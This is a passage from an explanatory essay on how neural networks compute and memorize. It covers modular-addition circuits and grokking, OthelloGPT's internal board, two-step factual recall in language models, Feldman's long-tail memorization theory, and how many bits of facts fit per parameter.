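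Later work found the variants more alike. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined hundreds of networks and the published Clock and Pizza models. In the first layer, both published models arranged the pairs of inputs in the disc expected from adding two points on a circle. They conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". This would also cast doubt on the name that Kantamneni and Tegmark gave to addition in GPT-J. But Zhong and colleagues relied largely on the final scores, which did differ between the two models, so the networks may start from the same disc and process it differently in later steps.

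*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proposes that all these networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the exact theorem, if a modulus is a product of factors, no two of which share a divisor greater than 1, then a number's remainders on division by those factors determine its remainder modulo the product. For example, modulo 91, which is 7 × 13, several numbers leave remainder 3 on division by 7 and several leave remainder 10 on division by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

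A prime modulus such as 113 has no such factors, but a wave can still give nearly equal support to a group of candidates. For k = 14, these are the numbers within a few steps of 8 from the right answer. For 50 + 80, the right answer is 17, and the group includes 9, 17, 25 and 33, with the strongest support for 17. Another frequency gives a different group. McCracken and colleagues call these groups approximate cosets, and adding the waves has roughly the same effect as intersecting exact cosets.

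A few frequencies are enough to pick out the right answer. The researchers' theorem implies that for a modulus of 113, four frequencies chosen at random have at least an even chance of putting the right answer more than 0.4 ahead of every wrong one. For a modulus of a million, 12 frequencies have at least the same chance of putting it 1.2 ahead. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. The one exception was networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable representation of the inputs, which learned every possible frequency. Adding a layer or a trainable representation reduced the number to a handful, and the researchers don't know why.

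In networks without attention, McCracken and colleagues could replace the neurons in every layer with simple waves and keep perfect accuracy. Deeper transformers needed more complicated waves after the first layer. The shared algorithm is deliberately abstract and doesn't specify how a network multiplies or combines its waves. Different networks can therefore fit it more easily, but we learn less about any one network from the fit.

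Networks trained on modular multiplication show that a mechanism can look messy because of how it is analyzed. Earlier analyses found that these networks used all frequencies at once, which suggested a less readable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the choice of waves, which suited addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two of them amounts to adding their exponents. For example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which equals 5. When the analysis used waves that run along such exponents instead of the numbers themselves, it found that the network used only a few frequencies, as in addition, and multiplied by adding exponents.

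### Why the memorized answers disappear

Weight decay shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at every training step. A weight keeps its size only if reducing the error keeps pushing it back up, so of two solutions that fit the training data equally well, weight decay favours the one with smaller weights. Memorizing takes more total weight for every additional pair, whereas the wave method needs about the same amount for any number of pairs, so with enough pairs the wave method needs less.

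The effect of training set size fits this explanation. Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalized immediately, those trained on 30 to 50% generalized after a delay, and those trained on 10 or 20% still hadn't generalized after 40,000 epochs.

To see when the switch happened, they removed the five final frequencies from the network's output at each stage of training and checked how well it still did on the training pairs. At first this made little difference, because the network was relying on memorized answers. From about epoch 1,400, removing the frequencies hurt performance more and more, although accuracy on unseen pairs had barely moved. The wave method was mostly in place by epoch 9,400, before weight decay removed most of what was left of the memorized answers and the errors they caused on unseen pairs. The jump in accuracy on unseen pairs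 was therefore a late result of a gradual change in the network.

He and colleagues describe the first stage differently. In their networks, each neuron already contained a mix of waves at several frequencies while the network was memorizing. The frequency that began strongest and best aligned between the two layers grew fastest, and weight decay removed the others. On this account, training refined an imperfect version of the method instead of replacing a separate table. The two accounts come from different architectures, and both could be right.

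Training loss, the error on the training data, can stay nearly flat through all of this. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, chose a stretch of training in advance and followed 20 networks through it. The training loss varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to more than 90%. A new output layer, fitted to the training pairs alone, reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs over 3,000 steps before the network's own output did. The hidden neurons therefore contained a usable method well before the network made good use of it. The study used an unusual training rule with steps of fixed length, which keeps the weights moving even when the loss is flat.

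Researchers disagree about whether grokking requires weight decay. Nanda's networks never grokked without some form of regularization, meaning a measure that discourages overfitting. Randomly switching off neurons during training also worked, but penalizing the absolute size of the weights didn't. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular arithmetic without weight decay, in networks whose weights grew throughout training. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) finds a similar small set of frequencies in networks that grokked without weight decay, though it calls this evidence "very superficial". *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves for a simplified model that generalization can come late without weight decay.

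Weight decay can matter a lot even where it isn't strictly necessary. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a model with 12,000 parameters was trained on addition modulo 10. It grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, in 90% with weight decay of 0.1, and in none with weight decay of 1.0, which was strong enough to prevent learning altogether. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) also found that weight decay was the most important factor, but that it helped only within a narrow range. Weight decay is therefore a good explanation of the switch in Nanda's network, but it doesn't turn lookup tables into algorithms in general.

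### How far the case carries over to large models

The delay in grokking depends on training many times on a limited set of examples. When Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add five-digit numbers and gave it new random problems at each step, its errors on training and test problems fell together. When they restricted it to 700 problems, the delay came back. Large language models train mostly on text they haven't seen before, so there is little reason to expect a long phase of pure memorization followed by a sudden improvement in ordinary arithmetic.

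The small network also had only one task, which has a short, exact solution. In a language model, addition competes with everything else in the text for the same weights. A set of rough rules that already gets 97% of sums right leaves little error for further training to reduce, and weight decay can favour a compact method only if training finds one that works with smaller weights. This may be why the same heuristics kept developing in Pythia 6.9B between the checkpoints that Nikankin and colleagues examined, with no sign of a switch to a compact method.

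Nanda and colleagues' analysis took a lot of manual work on a network with a single circuit, and they write that it is unclear whether everything a large model does has an understandable explanation. They think it more plausible that small networks will help researchers recognize fragments of larger ones. The groups of waves that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B look like such a fragment. But the periods of these waves suit decimal numbers, while the small network's frequencies depended on its random starting weights, so a large model may use the same method with different waves.

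## Othello and two-step recall

The way Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months suggests that a network can use many rules at once within a step and still take its steps in order. The board game Othello is good for studying this because researchers know exactly what the intermediate result should be.

### A board inside a move predictor

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour, so a disc can change colour many times in a game.

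Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to predict legal Othello moves from lists of earlier moves. The model, now known as OthelloGPT, has 8 layers and about 25 million parameters. It learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, with no information about the rules or the board. Its top prediction is illegal about once in 10,000 moves.

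To find out whether the model tracks the board, Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read the state of a square from the model's activations. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%, but linear probes, which use only weighted sums, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Later researchers got linear probes above 99% accuracy by changing the labels from black, white and empty to mine, yours and empty, from the view of the player about to move. The old labels were hard for a linear probe because "mine" means black on black's turns and white on white's turns, and no weighted sum of ownership and turn can express that.

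A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the important test is whether changing that information changes the model's predictions. When researchers edited the activations so that the probe read a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, also checked for a second copy of the board. They removed the directions that their probe used after layer 5 and trained a new linear probe on what remained. The new probe's accuracy was 33%, no better than guessing among three labels, compared with 99.4% for the original.

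These results suggest that the model works in two stages:

board = u(moves), legal moves = v(board)

The prediction is a composition, v(u(moves)). The stages overlap somewhat, since even very early layers contain some information about which moves are legal. But the editing experiments show that the second stage uses the result of the first.

### From moves to board

In 2024, researchers examined the two stages and concluded that OthelloGPT had probably learned a bag of heuristics, though they could not rule out that it had also learned a compact algorithm. Singh and colleagues later extended this analysis.

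For the first stage, the 2024 group traced one rule in detail. When a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron in layer 1 shifts the recorded state of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", meaning owned by the opponent, who just moved. A neuron in layer 0 suppresses this shift if B4 is empty, and attention heads supply information about whether anyone has played on B4.

This rule is sometimes wrong. If A4 was legal because of a different line, B4 or C4 can still belong to the player about to move. The neuron fires anyway, and the model takes more layers to reach the right board. The recorded state of many squares rises and falls repeatedly through layers 0 to 4, as one would expect if many unreliable rules were correcting one another.

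The neuron's rule also applies only to row 4, whereas a human player would recognize the same situation one row down. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, the working note behind the example, presents the idea that such circuits compute the whole board as a hypothesis that still needs checking. Singh and colleagues also point to later work that found "flip" circuits, which pass changes of ownership along from move to move and don't fit this kind of rule. The evidence that the first stage is a bag of heuristics is therefore suggestive but limited.

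This network has too few layers to work through a game one move at a time, because a game can last 60 moves and the model has 8 layers. It also can't take the finished board from the previous move and update it. If the board after move 19 is ready only after layer 5, the computation for move 20 can first read it in layer 6, when the board after move 20 should already be finished. The model has to use earlier, partly worked-out information, and rules that are usually right are one way to do that.

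### From board to legal moves

The second stage is better understood. A move on an empty square is legal if, in at least one direction, a line of opposing discs runs from that square to one of the player's own. There are 1,036 such patterns across all squares, directions and line lengths, with 15 to 18 for each playable square.

The 2024 group treated each MLP neuron as a detector that is on when its activation exceeds a threshold, and compared it with these patterns on 60,000 boards. They found 610 neurons that detected a group of patterns almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99. F1 is high only if a detector finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. In layers 4 to 6, neurons with F1 above 0.99 that promote a single move covered 75.2% of the patterns. Lowering the F1 threshold to 0.9 and including neurons that promote several moves raised coverage to 90.6%.

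Removing one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average and barely changed the probabilities of other moves. In the last layer, removing a pattern neuron raised the probability of its move by 15%, so those neurons suppress their moves. The researchers suggest that this helps the model spread probability evenly over the legal moves, which is the best prediction for random games.

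Singh and colleagues automated the search by training a decision tree for each neuron. Each tree used a sequence of yes-or-no questions, such as "is D1 yours?", to predict the neuron's activation from the board and the latest move. Trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Some of the others may follow rules too long for such a tree. For example, a line with four trapped discs involves six squares.

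They then tested whether the trees identify the right neurons. For each playable square, they chose two patterns that make it legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They set the neurons for one pattern to zero and compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal with positions where only the other did. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 block:

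| Effect on the move | Legal through the targeted pattern | Legal through the other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |

The effect is specific to the pattern, but in about two thirds of the targeted cases the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so other neurons must also support the move, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. The results were weaker for the 12 playable squares around the centre, where the model may share more of its mechanisms between squares.

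In a more demanding test, they replaced all the well-described neurons in several layers with the outputs of their trees, and the model still predicted legal moves accurately. When they used each neuron's average activation instead, performance fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. This is better evidence than the ablations alone, because the trees had to supply usable activations, not just identify important neurons.

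So the second stage is largely a bag: its detectors work side by side, and their order doesn't matter. But its rules are much more precise than the A4 rule. Each pattern is enough to make its move legal on any board, and together the 1,036 patterns are the complete rule for legal moves, written out case by case. Written this way, the rule is also compositionally sparse, because each pattern checks at most eight squares and a move is legal if any of its patterns is present.

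### How good is the board?

Other networks also seem to learn the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, and the features were very similar across models.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) were more sceptical in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They tested whether a model trained on Othello relies on the board when it learns something new, which they call having an "inductive bias" towards the board. In each of 100 trials, they gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the model further on 100 examples. A model with this bias should make the same prediction for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should often make different predictions for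 lists that lead to different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, their transformer scored 0.70 for the first and 0.62 for the second.

The model treated different boards more alike when they allowed the same legal moves, as did the four other kinds of network in the study. In a related experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a model to draw the whole board. It often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. The researchers conclude that the models often recover "enough of" the board to find the legal moves.

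It is unclear how strongly this counts against an internal board. A transformer with no Othello training, which certainly had no internal board, scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same tests, so the scores don't directly measure whether a model has one. Random labels are also unrelated to individual squares, and a model that stores the board square by square might reasonably tend to give similar boards similar labels.

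The results also conflict less with accurate probes than they seem to. A probe that is right on 99.4% of squares, with independent errors, gets all 64 squares right only about 68% of the time. An incomplete board can still be the intermediate result in a composition. Vafa and colleagues' findings suggest that training shapes this result to suit the next step, which needs only the squares that affect legal moves.

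Research on another task shows why behaviour alone can mislead. A 2024 study led by Vafa concluded that a transformer trained on taxi routes was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examined the inside of such a model, trained on random walks, and found an accurate map of Manhattan that the model used to navigate. The model sometimes lost track of its current position, and strengthening the signal for that position, or suppressing interference, substantially restored its performance.

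OthelloGPT may well have both a usable representation of the board and a set of brittle shortcuts. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) uses it as an example of a world model that explains only part of a network's behaviour. Some neurons, for instance, respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which helps because corner and edge squares are rarely legal early in the game.

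### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Two-step recall raises the same issue in a language model. A model could complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by first retrieving Texas and then its capital, or by using a memorized direct link from Dallas to Austin.

Two-step recall needs far fewer table entries when a model stores many cities and several facts about each city's state. Suppose it stores 10,000 US cities. A table from city to state needs 10,000 entries and a table from state to capital needs 50, for a total of 10,050. Adding each state's governor and largest university raises the total to 10,150. Direct tables from city to capital, governor and university would need 30,000.

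Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to this prompt with the same method they used for 36 + 59. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features for naming a capital, activate features that promote "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital led to answers that weren't capitals.

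The strongest test changed only the intermediate result, replacing the features for Texas with those for California from a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. If the answer had come entirely from a memorized link between Dallas and Austin, the swap should not have produced the capital of California. Some other replacements required stronger activation of the new features, especially when the new place wasn't a US state.

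But Lindsey and colleagues also found positive connections that run directly from the Dallas features to "Austin", without passing through Texas. They write that parallel mechanisms of this kind are "the rule, not the exception". The last step of the path through Texas is also partly parallel, because the Texas features and the capital features each make "Austin" more likely, both directly and through other features. Each set of features narrows down the answer, as the rough sum and the last digit do in addition.

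### How much the Dallas case supports

*Position* cites this finding as "direct evidence" of multi-step reasoning in language models and as support for the view that compositional sparsity occurs in practice. *Position* is right that the model doesn't rely only on a memorized answer. The finding is relevant to the claim about learned networks because the intermediate result is inside the model and changing it changes the answer.

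It is still one prompt in one model, though, and Lindsey and colleagues offer their examples only as "existence proofs". The result also fits the rival view in *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, an essay arguing that a bag of heuristics is a useful model of everything a network computes. The essay allows later layers to use the outputs of earlier heuristics and counts recalling a single fact as a heuristic, so Dallas to Texas to Austin would be two heuristics in a row. It concedes that almost anything can count as a bag of heuristics if the bag is large enough. Since both views would have predicted the result, it does little to decide between them.

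*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) provides a second example. Given pairs such as Lausanne and Bern, Gemma 2 27B first identified the unstated country and then its capital. It identified the country mainly through a small set of attention heads, and it relied more on the two-step route when the prompt included more examples.

A broader comparison shows that such cases aren't representative. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested 18 two-step tasks, such as going from a film to its director and then to the director's year of birth. They looked for the intermediate result by applying the model's final scoring step to the vectors in earlier layers, which shows which words the model would favour if it stopped there. They examined only problems where the model could do each step separately, and dropped six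 tasks with too few successes.

Llama 3 3B almost always produced the English opposite as an intermediate result when turning an English word into its opposite in Spanish, but it almost never produced the director's name when going from a film to the director's year of birth. In 82% of individual problems, there was either a strong signal for the intermediate result or almost no signal. Accuracy had little to do with whether the intermediate result appeared, so a correct answer is weak evidence of how the model reached it.

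Khandelwal and Pavlick could partly predict which tasks the model would do directly, without an intermediate step. For some tasks, adding the same fixed vector to any input's vector gives a vector close to the answer's. The better this worked for a task, the weaker the signs of an intermediate step, and this relationship accounted for 65% of the variation in those signs between tasks. Perhaps the model composes steps mainly when it hasn't learned a convenient shortcut. When the signs are missing, the model may also be storing the intermediate result in a form the method can't read, although a second way of reading the vectors and an intervention experiment gave similar results.

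Shortcuts can make models look better at composition than they are. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, performance drops by nearly a factor of three without direct links between the first and last items. Khandelwal and Pavlick also found many problems on which models could do each step but not both together. On four representative tasks, Llama 3 1B failed to combine the steps in 72% of the cases where it could do each one, and the 405-billion-parameter version failed in 39%. The 70-billion-parameter version did about as well as the largest one.

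*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces these failures to a mismatch in format between layers. An ordinary transformer has different weights in every layer, so it may be able to look up a fact in one layer but not apply that lookup to a result that appears in another. Running the same layers repeatedly made the formats match and made two-step recall much more reliable.

### Two separate questions

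Discussions of heuristics and algorithms often run two questions together. One is whether a network's parts work in parallel or in sequence. The other is whether they are structured, in the sense that a short description generates all of them, or whether someone would have to list them one by one. Any combination is possible:

| | A short description generates the parts | The parts need a list |
|---|---|---|
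| Parallel | Waves in modular addition, line patterns in Othello | Lookup table for sums |
| In sequence | Column addition | City to state, then state to capital |

Some textbook algorithms are parallel too, such as carry look-ahead, which works out the carries in an addition together instead of one after another. The Dallas case, by contrast, has a clear order, but no formula gives the state for each city, so the model has to memorize those facts whichever route it takes.

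Replacing Texas with California and editing the board in OthelloGPT both give evidence about the order of the steps, but neither shows that the rules within a step have a common structure. Counting neurons doesn't settle that either, because a transformer can't apply one detector to every square in turn. Even a programmer writing the weights by hand from a one-sentence rule for legal moves would need separate copies of the same check for different parts of the board.

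## Memorizing rare facts and rare examples

Researchers use the word "memorization" both when a network stores facts, such as which state each city is in, and when it stores things that have little in common with such facts.

A network can memorize noise. Storing the label "truck" for a photograph of a cat lowers the error on the training data but helps with nothing else. A network can also memorize an arbitrary fact, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball. Nothing in the name implies the sport, so more data would not let the network replace this fact with a rule, but the fact is useful for any question about Jordan's sport, however it is worded. Finally, a network can memorize a rare instance of a regular pattern, such as the only training photograph of a bobsled seen from behind. With more photographs, it could replace the stored example with a general rule for how bobsleds look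 from behind.

The usual measure doesn't separate these cases. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines how far a learner memorizes the label of training example i as

mem(i) = P(right on i, trained on all the data) − P(right on i, trained on all the data except i)

If networks label the bobsled correctly 95% of the time when it is in their training data and 15% of the time when it isn't, its memorization score is the difference, 0.8. The cat labeled "truck" could have the same score.

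### Why a good learner stores single examples

Image classifiers often fit their training data almost perfectly, including mislabeled pictures. Feldman argued that for some kinds of data, a learner must fit its training data this closely to be as accurate as possible on new examples, whereas textbooks treat such fitting as a fault that more careful training should remove.

The argument assumes that data consist of many subpopulations, such as bobsleds from behind or one species of bird in flight, and that a learner can't do well on a subpopulation before seeing a member of it. In an invented example with 100 training photographs, each subpopulation has one of two labels, and the labels of the others give no information about it.

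| | Uncommon subpopulations | Very rare subpopulations |
|---|---|---|
| How many there are | 50 | 5,000 |
| Share of all photographs, each | 1% | 0.01% |
| Average number seen exactly once in training | 18.5 | 49.5 |
| Share of new photographs from those seen once | 18.5% | 0.5% |

A learner that stores every label it sees, and guesses on subpopulations it hasn't seen, gets 33.9% of new photographs wrong on average. The error rate rises to 43.4% if the learner also guesses on subpopulations it has seen only once.

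Nearly all of this difference comes from the uncommon subpopulations. Ignoring only the very rare ones would add 0.25 percentage points to the error. But the learner can't tell the uncommon from the very rare, since a subpopulation that has appeared once looks the same whether it makes up 1% of all photographs or 0.01%. The learner therefore has to store all 68 examples to benefit from the 18 or 19 useful ones.

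Feldman's theorem puts a price on each single example that a learner gets wrong:

extra error ≥ τ · (number of single examples it gets wrong)

Here τ is the average true frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once. In the example, τ is about 0.28%. A learner that guesses on the 68 examples from such subpopulations gets 34 wrong, which adds about 9.5 percentage points to its error.

The increase in error from ignoring examples seen only once depends on how the frequencies are distributed. If five common subpopulations with 10% of the data each replaced the 50 uncommon ones, almost everything seen once would be very rare, and ignoring it would raise the error by only the 0.25 points. So the argument requires a long tail, meaning many rare cases that together make up a large share of the data, and enough of them must have a frequency of about 1/n, where n is the number of training examples.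 One of Feldman's examples has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the k-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/k. About 17% of the training examples are then the only one from their subpopulation. With ten classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit these examples has an error about 7 points higher.

The same reasoning applies to some mislabeled pictures. If the observed label of a single example is still the one most likely to be correct, the learner does best to use it, even though it will sometimes memorize a wrong label. Because real photographs never repeat exactly, Feldman also has to assume that a network that gets one member of a subpopulation right will tend to get others right too. This is plausible for networks that represent similar images in similar ways.

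### Which examples matter to which

Computing these scores directly would mean retraining a network without each example, which often takes millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used far fewer runs. They trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each image was missing from the training data of about 600 networks, so they could use the same 2,000 networks to compare training with and without any image. They did the same with 4,000 networks each for CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

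On ImageNet, about 32% of training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6.

The theory also predicts, more specifically, that individual memorized images should help with individual new ones. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and only 35 in MNIST, where the digits vary little and there are many examples of each. The ImageNet pairs involved 1,462 test images, and 1,298 of those depended on a single training image.

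For CIFAR-100 they then removed the training images in these pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000, and retrained. Overall test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of this drop came from the 888 test images in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. The removed images had therefore helped almost exclusively with the test images they were paired with, as the theory predicts.

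The effect is modest on ImageNet, involving 2.92% of test images. Some of it is an artifact of how people collected the pictures. The pairs with the strongest influence, above 40 points, were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, though more than 80% of the pairs fell below that level.

When Feldman and Zhang trained the whole network on CIFAR-100, 18,099 images had memorization scores of at least 0.25. The number dropped to 38 when they kept the earlier layers, already trained on all the images, and retrained only the last layer. The memorized examples had already shaped the earlier layers, so the last layer did not hold a separate list of exceptions.

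### Storing details that turn out not to matter

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument from labels to whole examples. Suppose each picture has 1,000 black or white pixels. All members of a class share 100 fixed pixels, and the other 900 are set by coin flips. A learner with one example of the class can't tell which pixels are fixed, so it has to keep information about all 1,000 to recognize the next member. A second example rules out about half of the 900, because the two pictures differ there. After ten examples, fewer than two of the 900 remain on average.

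They proved that for tasks of this kind, any learner with near-optimal accuracy must store a number of bits proportional to n · d, where n is the number of examples and d the size of each, and that much of this information is irrelevant to the task. The result holds for every learning method and type of model. For some of the tasks, a far smaller model would do just as well if the learner had enough data to find it. The size of a trained network can therefore reflect a shortage of examples more than the complexity of what it is learning.

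The proofs assume that subpopulations are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language and images. Later work has tested and extended the theory, but the doubt remains. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test Feldman's account on language tasks. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) again finds memorization necessary in settings where the learner has only one relevant sample. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) still considers it unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets.

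Memorization and composition can also support each other. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine rare items it has memorized to handle cases it has never seen. Two-step recall, as in the Dallas example, combines memorized facts in this way.

### Looking for the table of athletes

Language models store many arbitrary facts. *Fact Finding*, a 2023 series of posts by a Google DeepMind team that included Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, investigated how. To keep the task narrow, the team gave Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, the names of 1,500 athletes and asked whether each plays baseball, basketball or American football.

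The team could explain the start and end of the process. Early attention heads combine the first name and surname at the surname's position. Five MLP layers then turn the combination into a vector from which a weighted sum can read off the sport. When the team ran these five layers without the rest of the model, the layers still produced the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

The team made little progress in understanding the five layers. They ruled out some simple accounts but found no single layer or small set of neurons that contained the table. The layers also depended on one another, so they were not just five copies of the same lookup. A toy network that mapped pairs of whole numbers to arbitrary labels was no easier to understand, although the team knew everything it had to store.

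In a separate post, the Google DeepMind team considered whether and how pure memorization can be explained. An intermediate result is worth computing if many inputs share it and it narrows down the answer. The carry in addition meets both conditions. Many athletes share the first name "Michael", but it barely narrows down their sport. The fact that an athlete plays in a team of five would narrow it down, but the network would have to look that up too. About all it can do is combine parts of the name until they identify one person. At the extreme, it could scramble each name into an arbitrary code and attach the answer to the code, as a hash table does. The codes would technically be intermediate results, but they would have no meaning.

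The team's best guess was that these layers have little further structure to find, though they couldn't rule out more. They recommended treating the lookup as a black box and studying its output vectors. One group's failure to find structure is weak evidence by itself, since better tools might succeed, but it counts for more here because there is an independent reason to expect it.

The steps after the lookup are easier to interpret. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts about which country the Colosseum is in, and found that several independent mechanisms each contribute to the scores and overlap on the correct answer. Factual recall thus ends in the same kind of sum as arithmetic. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) construct, without training, MLP weights that store a given set of facts. Researchers could use such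 networks to test their tools against a known answer.

### How much fits in a parameter

A lookup with no internal structure should take up a predictable amount of space in a model. Measuring that space requires separating what the model has stored from what it can work out. A model that outputs all 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰, for example, may have memorized them or calculated them. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) separate the two with a second model that represents the general patterns in the data. They use both models to compress a text, and count as memorized only the bits that the trained model saves beyond what the second model saves.

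Random data has no general patterns, so anything a model stores about it is memorized. Morris and colleagues trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704. As they added sequences, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers for the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

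When trained on ordinary text, the models stored datasets small enough to fit within this capacity. Their performance on new text began to improve only once the dataset exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room for every example has to share information between examples, and so learns reusable patterns. This is similar to the explanation of why memorized sums disappear in grokking.

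A newer result seems at first to contradict any fixed rate. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form (subject, relation, object) and looked for the smallest model that learned them all. The required width (the length of the model's vectors) grew only logarithmically with the number of facts. For 49,920 facts, the attention and MLP layers had 4,617 parameters, fewer than one for every ten facts.

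The rest of the storage was in the embedding table, which holds one vector for each of the 16,640 entities and three relations. At a width of 19, the table has about 316,000 parameters, 99% of the total. Specifying one of 16,640 possible objects takes about 14 bits, so all the facts together take about 700,000 bits, or 2.2 per parameter. Basareh and colleagues got between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for every dataset of 1,560 facts or more. Earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li had found about 2 bits per parameter on artificial biographies when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. The logarithm therefore doesn't remove the need to store the entries, because the model stored most of them in the embedding table, which grows with the number of entities.

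In the same experiments, Basareh and colleagues also tested tables with some structure. In one version, every relation was symmetric, like "is a sibling of", so half the facts followed from the other half. In another, a third of the facts followed from combining two others, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". With 360 facts or more, both versions needed a narrower model than random facts did, but only after an extensive search for good training settings. When the researchers tuned just the learning rate and batch size, the structured facts needed as much width as the random ones. So whether training finds the regularities in a table or stores every fact can depend on the training settings.

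At 2 bits per parameter, the sports of 1,500 athletes would fit into about 1,200 parameters. The five MLP layers that the DeepMind team studied have roughly 260 million parameters, which the model also uses for everything else it does at that depth. There is little reason to expect the athletes' sports to be stored in parameters that are used for nothing else.

Large models show the same pattern for real facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions about facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge, such as the year an obscure institution opened. If the plausible range is about 500 years, each such date takes about 9 bits to store. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, which accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy.

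Newer models did not recall rare facts noticeably better than older ones of the same size. Li estimates a gain of about 1.6 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If knowledge of rare facts had improved as quickly as performance on standard benchmarks, the gain would have been about 15 points. Better training methods have let small models reason as well as much larger ones once did, but apparently haven't let them store more obscure facts. We would expect this if there are compact methods of reasoning that training can find, but no compact way to store obscure facts.

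### Removing the weights that few examples use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate memorized content from general skills in a model's weights using curvature, which is how sharply the model's error rises when the weights shift in a given direction. A direction that matters for one memorized passage has high curvature for that passage and almost none for the rest of the training text. Its curvature is therefore low when averaged over millions of tokens, as Goodfire's *understanding memorization via loss curvature* explains, while a direction that many texts use keeps a high average.

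The researchers estimated these averages for OLMo-2 7B on about 20 million tokens, and removed the flattest directions from the MLP weights in three of its 32 layers. The table gives the share of its original score that the model kept on each type of task, as a range over several tests:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the answer in a supplied text | 93–99% |
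| Questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

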